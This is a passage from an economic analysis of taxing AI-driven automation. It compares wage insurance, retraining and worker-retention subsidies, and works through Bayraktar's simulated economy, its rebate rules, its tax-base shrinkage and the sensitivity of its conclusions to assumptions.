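The best evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). An American programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade offered wage insurance to those aged 50 or over. It covered up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Younger workers could get only extended unemployment benefits with compulsory training. The study uses records on 76,500 workers to compare people just above and just below the age limit. Some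 other benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the study separates out the effect of those benefits using workers whose employers' applications to the programme had been turned down.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference faded away after four years, but by then, not counting the insurance payments, they had earned over $18,000 more than the comparison group, which had earned about $69,000. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The study finds little sign of lower pay in the new jobs, despite the fear that wage insurance will lead people to settle for worse jobs because the government makes up part of the difference.

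It also reports that eligibility raised by 10 percentage points the share of their old earnings that workers recovered, a figure that can be used directly in the model. If η rose from 0.30 to 0.40, the corrective tax would fall from $17,500 to $15,000, and the firm would automate 400 tasks instead of 350.

According to the study, the programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. This is good news for displaced workers but weakens one argument for the automation tax, since a programme that covers its own costs doesn't need new funding. The tax would then have to be justified by the automation it prevents.

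The result may not carry over to mass displacement, though. Hyman and colleagues warn that their calculation doesn't cover a programme for a much larger share of displaced workers. If thousands of former clerks apply for the same few jobs, helping one of them apply faster may only delay another's return to work. Similar schemes have also done worse elsewhere, and small differences in their rules seem to matter a great deal. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the difference but had modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In Germany, few people used a scheme that required them to apply before starting the new job.

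Retraining is slower, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer it in the long run because a worker with new skills no longer needs the payment. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people in publicly funded American training with similar people who only got help with their job search. Training raised the earnings of people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. In an earlier version of the paper, with data to 2023, they estimated that the gains were 25% smaller for exposed workers than for less exposed ones.

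For someone who used to earn $50,000, an extra $12,000 a year would raise η by 0.24 and cut the corrective tax by $6,000. These figures are probably too optimistic as an average. People who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't, and matching on recorded characteristics can't fully correct for this. The gains also came mainly from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, which can take only a limited number of newcomers.

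The model also gives a test for training tax credits like the one Rajan proposes. Displaced workers in the example spend half of their income on the industry's product, so taking $1,000 off the annual tax is justified only if the training raises the worker's income by at least $2,000 a year. If it raises income by less, part of the credit is a refund for automating.

Retraining may not be better than wage insurance, even in the long run. Using data from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

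An equal payment to each displaced worker does not account for how differently they will fare. According to a Brookings Institution study covered by Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026), 37.1 million American workers are highly exposed to AI. About 70% of them are in occupations whose workers are well placed to move to other jobs, but 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, may struggle to do so. Wage insurance partly adjusts for this by paying more to people whose wages fall further. It pays nothing to someone who finds no new job, so a fund would still need money for direct payments.

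### Paying firms to keep workers

The government could also spend the revenue on a subsidy, σ, for each task that a worker still does. A firm that automates a task would then pay the tax and lose the subsidy, so the effective rate is τ + σ. The payroll tax cut described earlier works this way, but the calculation there ignored leakage.

In the example with many firms, the two have to add up to 0.35, and the revenue after leakage has to cover the subsidies:

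τ + σ = 0.35

σ(1 − *a*) = (1 − ω)τ*a*

With *a* at 35% and ω at 15%, τ is about 0.24 and σ about 0.11. The firm pays $12,000 for each automated task and receives $5,500 for each worker it keeps. It automates 350 tasks, the same number as under a tax of $17,500.

Firms would much prefer this version. The firm with 1,000 tasks pays $4.2 million and gets back about $3.6 million. Lower automation across the industry also raises its profit by $3.1 million before tax, so it ends up $2.4 million better off than with no policy. Under the plain tax, it was $3.1 million worse off. Leakage is also smaller because less money passes through the treasury.

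The 350 displaced workers get nothing, and a lot of the money goes to jobs that would have survived without any policy (about 300 of the 650 subsidised). This allocation doesn't weaken the incentive, but it is hard to defend to someone who has just been laid off.

The shrinking base also causes more trouble here than under any other rule. When firms automate less, there are fewer automated tasks to tax and *more* workers to subsidise. Suppose the government sets the tax at $12,000 and the subsidy at $5,500, but AI costs $25,000 per task instead of $15,000. The firm automates only 150 tasks, which bring in $1.5 million after leakage, and the subsidies cost $4.7 million. If AI is free, the scheme has a surplus of $4.7 million instead. To balance the budget while keeping the effective rate at $17,500, the government would have to reset both amounts as AI got cheaper:

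| Cost of AI per task | Automation | Tax per automated task | Subsidy per retained worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 15% | $15,200 | $2,300 |
| $15,000 | 35% | $12,000 | $5,500 |
| $0 | 65% | $6,800 | $10,700 |

Firms would also have reason to inflate the number of workers they keep. A company could split one full-time job into two part-time ones, or put contractors on the payroll. Paying the rebate by hours worked would remove the gain from splitting jobs. Adding contractors is harder to prevent, because some of them would be doing work that AI might otherwise do.

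The government could split the revenue left after leakage equally between displaced workers and subsidies. A tax of $14,200 and a subsidy of $3,300 would then keep the effective rate at $17,500. Each displaced worker would get about $6,100 a year, less than half of what they would get if all the revenue from the plain tax went to displaced workers. But firms would be slightly better off than with no policy, and a tax that firms don't fight may be easier to pass and to keep.

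## A simulated economy with the tax, the shrinking base and the rebate

The examples so far cover a single industry in which wages, savings and the number of skilled workers don't respond to the tax. In a whole economy, a large tax on automation would change all three. Bayraktar simulates such an economy, in which firms pay a tax of τ*a*, 15% of the revenue is lost, and households receive the rest.

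### The households and the firms

Before automation, half of the households are low-skilled and half are high-skilled. A high-skilled worker earns 1.67 times as much as a low-skilled one, which is about the American pay gap between people with a bachelor's degree and those with only a high school diploma. Households move between the two groups at random. They can't borrow or buy insurance against falling into the lower group, so their only protection is to save. Poor low-skilled households spend about 28 cents of an extra dollar, and rich high-skilled ones spend about 14 cents.

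Firms weigh the benefit of automating further against a rising cost, as in the single-industry model. But here *a* is an index of how intensively firms use the technology, not the share of tasks they automate, so an *a* of 0.35 in this economy has nothing to do with the 35% of earlier sections. In the main scenario, which Bayraktar calls "adverse incidence", automation has these effects at the level that untaxed firms choose:

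| | No automation | *a* = 0.526 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Paid work per low-skilled worker | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Paid work per high-skilled worker | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Share of capital that wears out each period | 6% | 19% |
| Share of households that are high-skilled | 50% | 31% |

The size of most of these effects is an assumption, not an estimate, and Bayraktar describes the combination as a stress test.

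The program then searches for a steady state, in which wages, the return on savings and the firms' choice are consistent with one another and stop changing. Individual households still gain and lose wealth, but the number at each level of wealth stays the same.

### What the tax does in the adverse scenario

In this table, everyone receives the same rebate. The average gain is the consumption equivalent, measured against the untaxed economy.

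| Tax rate | Automation | Consumption | Revenue | Lost | Rebate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.609 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.763 | 0.0393 | 0.0059 | 0.0334 | 41% |
| 0.20 | 0.284 | 0.891 | 0.0567 | 0.0085 | 0.0482 | 74% |
| 0.589 | 0 | 1.246 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 156% |

The tax base shrinks much as it did in the single industry. A tax of 0.20 prevents 46% of automation, so it collects 46% less than a forecast that ignores this response. Doubling the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 raises revenue by only 44%. Interpolating between these figures gives a peak revenue of about 0.06 at a rate of about 0.27. Households are best off under the tax that raises no revenue.

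It is surprising that consumption doubles when the economy gives up a technology that raises productivity by 10%. The model's accounts show why:

| | No automation | Untaxed automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.399 | 1.088 |
| Consumption | 1.246 | 0.609 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 0.152 | 0.390 |
| Automation costs and payments to outside owners | 0 | 0.089 |

About half of the lost consumption comes from lower output, because the combined effect of less capital and fewer skilled workers outweighs the gain in productivity. More than a third comes from replacing capital, because the scenario assumes that automation makes existing equipment obsolete.

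Prices adjust freely and firms sell everything they make, so none of the loss comes from missing customers, and the external cost *e* from the lost-sales argument doesn't exist in this economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* also sets output at what the economy can produce, so neither simulation can show whether spending cuts by laid-off workers would cause a slump. The May 2026 version of Bayraktar's paper still called the adverse scenario "demand-base erosion", which makes it sound closer to the lost-sales argument than it is.

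Ending automation cuts a high-skilled worker's pay by 29%, from 1.586 to 1.119, yet even the richest high-skilled households gain 115% on average, partly because the return on savings rises from 0.6% to 13.8% per period. The poorest low-skilled households, whose pay rises from 0.147 to 0.671, gain 198%. It is odd for a policy to more than double the living standards of every group, including the people whose wages it cuts, and this is a reason to look hard at the assumptions about capital.

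### How much of the gain comes from the rebate

The tax changes consumption by reducing automation and by moving money from firms to households. One can separate these effects by estimating what households would consume if firms automated to the same level without a tax or rebate. Bayraktar reports consumption of 0.916 at an automation level of 0.25 and 0.636 at a level of 0.50, both without a tax. Interpolating between them gives consumption of about 0.75 at the automation level firms choose under a tax of 0.10, and about 0.875 at the level they choose under a tax of 0.20.

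| Tax rate | Rise in consumption | From less automation | From the tax and rebate payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.154 | about 0.141 | about 0.013 |
| 0.20 | 0.282 | about 0.266 | about 0.016 |
| 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0 |

Deterrence therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the rise in each case.

The payments add less than the rebate itself (0.0334 at the lower rate) because households own part of what the government taxes. In the model, domestic households receive 45% of the profits from automation, and the rest goes to owners outside the household sector, such as foreign investors. Each dollar of tax costs households 45 cents in lost profits and returns 85 cents as a rebate, a net gain of 40 cents at the outside owners' expense. If households owned all the profits, they would lose 15 cents on each dollar of tax.

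Bayraktar uses a 15% loss in every tax experiment, so the results don't show directly how much the loss matters, but the accounts allow a rough estimate. If all the revenue were lost and nothing else changed, consumption would be about 0.73 at a tax of 0.10 and 0.84 at a tax of 0.20, still far above the 0.609 without a tax. In the single-industry example, losing half of the revenue was enough to cancel the benefit. The tax can lose so much revenue here and still help only because automation does so much damage in this scenario.

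### Comparing the rebate rules at the same tax rate

The simulation includes four rebate rules: equal payments, payments in proportion to wages, payments in proportion to total income, and a progressive rule that pays more to households with low wealth and low wages. The table that compares them uses a tax of 0.20 for the progressive rule and 0.10 for the other three, so the progressive rule's much larger average gain (74%, against 41% for equal payments) can't be attributed to the rebate rule alone.

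At equal rates, much of the difference disappears:

| Tax rate | Rebate rule | Consumption | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Equal payments | 0.763 | 40.6% |
| 0.10 | In proportion to wages | 0.759 | 34.3% |
| 0.10 | In proportion to total income | 0.759 | 34.0% |
| 0.20 | Equal payments | 0.891 | 73.5% |
| 0.20 | Progressive | 0.899 | 73.5% |

The tie in the last two rows is hard to explain. Paying more to people with high incomes lowers the average gain by about 6 percentage points, so paying more to the poor should raise it. A rebate that shrinks as a household's savings grow might discourage saving, which could offset the benefit. The figure could also be wrong.

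The rebate rule matters much more to the poorest households. With a tax of 0.20, equal payments give every household 0.048, while the progressive rule gives the poorest low-skilled households 0.112 and the richest high-skilled households 0.004. The fall in automation roughly doubles a low-skilled worker's pay, from 0.147 to about 0.29. Adding equal payments brings the total to about 0.34, and adding the progressive rebate brings it to about 0.41. The rebate adds little to total consumption, but for the poorest households the progressive rebate adds about three-quarters as much as the fall in automation does.

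### A government that wants the revenue

A tax of 0.589 leaves the government nothing to spend. In the May version, Bayraktar considers a government that values revenue for its own sake and judges a tax by

average gain + ν × revenue

where ν is the weight it puts on revenue. With ν at 10, the government still chooses 0.589. With ν at 20, it chooses 0.20 and lets firms go on automating. The switch comes at

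(1.562 − 0.735)/0.0567 ≈ 14.6

This sounds like an extreme preference for revenue. An average gain of 1 means doubling the untaxed consumption of 0.609, so at the threshold the government values a dollar in the treasury about as much as nine dollars of household consumption.

But the threshold compares only two tax rates, and a government could choose one in between. Interpolation between the reported results suggests that a tax of about 0.43 would leave automation at 0.10, collect about 0.043 and give an average gain of about 128%. With ν at 10, that tax scores 1.71, compared with 1.56 for the tax that ends automation. On the same rough figures, a government would do better to start cutting the tax once ν reaches about 5, when a dollar of revenue is valued at about three dollars of consumption. A finance ministry would therefore be tempted to preserve some of the tax base at a much lower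 ν than the published threshold.

### Changing the assumptions

In the adverse scenario, automation makes it harder for households to become high-skilled and easier for them to become low-skilled. At *a* = 0.526, low-skilled households move up at a rate of 0.34 per period instead of 0.50, and high-skilled households move down at a rate of 0.74 instead of 0.50. Bayraktar assumes this rather than claiming it is true of AI, and the July version tests the opposite assumption, that AI helps people move up.

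With automation held fixed, this one change raises consumption from 0.609 to 1.162. The loss compared with an economy without automation falls by 87%, from 0.637 to 0.084, so a tax has much less consumption to recover. The test doesn't show how much firms would automate under the new assumption or what the best tax would then be.

Leakage would also matter more. If a tax of 0.10 still reduced automation by 0.133 and collected the same revenue, deterrence would raise consumption by only about 0.02. The 0.0059 lost in administration would be over a quarter of that gain, compared with about 4% in the adverse scenario.

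The productivity-led scenario changes several assumptions together. Automation raises productivity more and displaces less low-skilled work, and it hardly affects how fast capital wears out. Firms choose an automation level of 0.427, and households save more:

| | No automation | *a* = 0.427 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.399 | 2.011 |
| Capital | 2.540 | 4.144 |
| Total wages | 0.895 | 1.055 |
| Consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 |
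| Consumption of poor low-skilled households | 0.844 | 0.702 |

In this scenario, a tax that ended automation would cut consumption by 15%, from 1.474 to 1.246. Deterring automation is therefore harmful here, although it produced nearly all the benefit in the adverse scenario.

Poor low-skilled households still lose from automation, though, and a rebate could help them more than the tax's effect on automation. With the productivity-led numbers, a tax of 0.10 would lower automation only to about 0.38, because the cost of automating rises steeply and firms are less sensitive to the tax. It would collect about 0.038, or 0.033 after a 15% loss. Poor low-skilled households make up 16% of the population, so if they received all of it, each would get about 0.20. That could make up the whole 0.175 they had lost in wages to automation, at a cost of perhaps 1% or 2% of total consumption. In practice,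 some households would save less in order to qualify. Bayraktar likewise suggests combining a revenue-raising tax with targeted payments in this scenario.

Whether firms automate too much in the productivity-led scenario depends on the policy index, which adds the wages of exposed workers to 0.6 times total consumption. In the May version's table, the index is highest at an automation level of 0.375. Firms choose 0.427, so this implies a small tax. A rough calculation from the model's equations suggests that the index is nearly flat around these levels, so a modest change in the numbers could move the best level above 0.427 and turn the tax into a subsidy. In the adverse scenario, the best level is zero even if exposed workers' wages get no extra weight.

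Running two scenarios and changing a few assumptions one at a time can't show which assumptions matter most in combination. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* varies many of its parameters at once and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the results. In that model, wealth inequality depends mostly on how widely returns differ between households, and less on how people respond to taxes, although the estimate for tax responses is imprecise. The same exercise on the adverse scenario would show how much its results depend on skill mobility and obsolete capital.

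The two models also differ in how much profit there is to tax. In Bayraktar's model, raising the share of automation profits that domestic households own from zero to 60% raises consumption only from 0.602 to 0.611, because those profits are about 2% of output. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the owners of AI models collect an eighth of output, which the paper describes as a cautious assumption. If the owners are abroad, most of that money leaves the country as licence fees. Taxes on robots or tokens largely miss it, and a tax on digital services or on the payments as they cross the border works better. A country that imports its AI might therefore get too little from an automation tax to fund much of a rebate. In the same simulation, a state that promises everyone an income on too thin a tax base runs up debt without limit.

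### The years before the economy settles

All of Bayraktar's comparisons leave out the years it takes to move from one settled economy to the other. An economy that gave up automation would have to build up its capital from 2.036 to 2.540, an increase equal to 83% of what households in the untaxed economy consume in a period, and someone would have to consume less in the meantime. Households in the model discount the future at 15% per period, so about half of the weight in their lifetime welfare falls on the first five periods. Bayraktar chose this rate partly because lower rates pushed savings to the edge of what the program could handle, and it isn't meant to describe real people. Someone who starts in the worse economy would gain less than the 156% calculated for people who have always lived in the better one.

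A model that includes the transition gives much smaller welfare gains. In Beraja and Zorzi (2022), the working-paper version of *Inefficient Automation*, the government slows automation by at least half while displaced workers look for new jobs, and welfare rises by about 4%, or about 6% if the government also cares about equality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the transition doesn't explain the whole gap between 4% and 156%. Beraja and Zorzi also find no reason to tax automation in the long run, once workers have moved, whereas the tax in the adverse scenario is permanent.

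Beraja and Zorzi agree with Bayraktar on one point. When they give each worker whose job is automated $10,000, the maximum under one American programme for workers displaced by trade, the gain is smaller than the gain from slowing automation. The payment reduces inequality, but it does little for workers who still can't borrow some years later. Combining the payment with the tax produces large gains.

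A policy that leads to a better settled economy can also make some people worse off during the transition, and comparing settled economies doesn't show those losses. In a model by Asriyan and colleagues (2026), automation takes over junior tasks, which shifts pay to later in people's careers. Fewer people then choose careers that depend on experience, and the economy eventually runs short of experienced workers. A policy could prevent this, but it would always hurt someone. For example, workers who are already experienced would lose, because the shortage raises their pay and they never had to accept the lower junior wages.

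The July version of Bayraktar's paper interprets its comparisons more cautiously than the May version. The May version concluded that automation can be "excessive" because firms ignore the fall in consumer demand. The July version says that the gap between the index's best level and the firms' choice "has no efficiency content". Showing that the market goes wrong would require finding a feasible policy that does better by a proper measure of welfare, including the transition.

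### Which scenario is the United States in?

If the two scenarios call for such different policies, a government needs to know which one it faces. Bayraktar estimates whether a little more automation would raise or lower the index in the current American economy:

0.0164 + 0.005 − 0.025 = −0.0036

The first number is the spending from each dollar that AI adds to share values. The second is the change in labour income across the economy, and the third is the wages lost by exposed workers. A negative total puts the United States on the adverse side, where, by the index, less automation would be better.

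Only the first number comes from data. The other two are placeholders, because nobody has yet measured how AI is changing labour incomes. According to Federal Reserve figures, the wealthiest 10% of households hold 87.4% of shares. The calculation assumes that they spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar and that everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The 0.8 cents is an estimate for the highest-earning fifth, which is a somewhat different group.

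Small changes to the placeholders would make the total positive. This would happen if exposed workers lost 0.021 instead of 0.025, or if labour income as a whole rose by 0.009 instead of 0.005. This calculation weights consumption and exposed wages equally, but with the simulation's weights of 0.6 and 1 the total would be about −0.012. Bayraktar's alternatives run from −0.034, if AI displaces many workers, to +0.076, if its benefits spread widely. Bayraktar therefore calls the result a boundary case.

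Bayraktar also applies the method to past technologies and reports no misses in five cases, but the test is weaker than it sounds. One of the five is the current American figure. For the Industrial Revolution, electrification and computers, Bayraktar had no comparable data and chose values to match historians' and economists' conclusions, so those cases could hardly fail. Only the figure for industrial robots is based on separate estimates. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered American wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, which gives a total of −0.0075. The underlying study didn't separately estimate the gains to the robots' owners, so the total counts only the two losses and could not have been positive.
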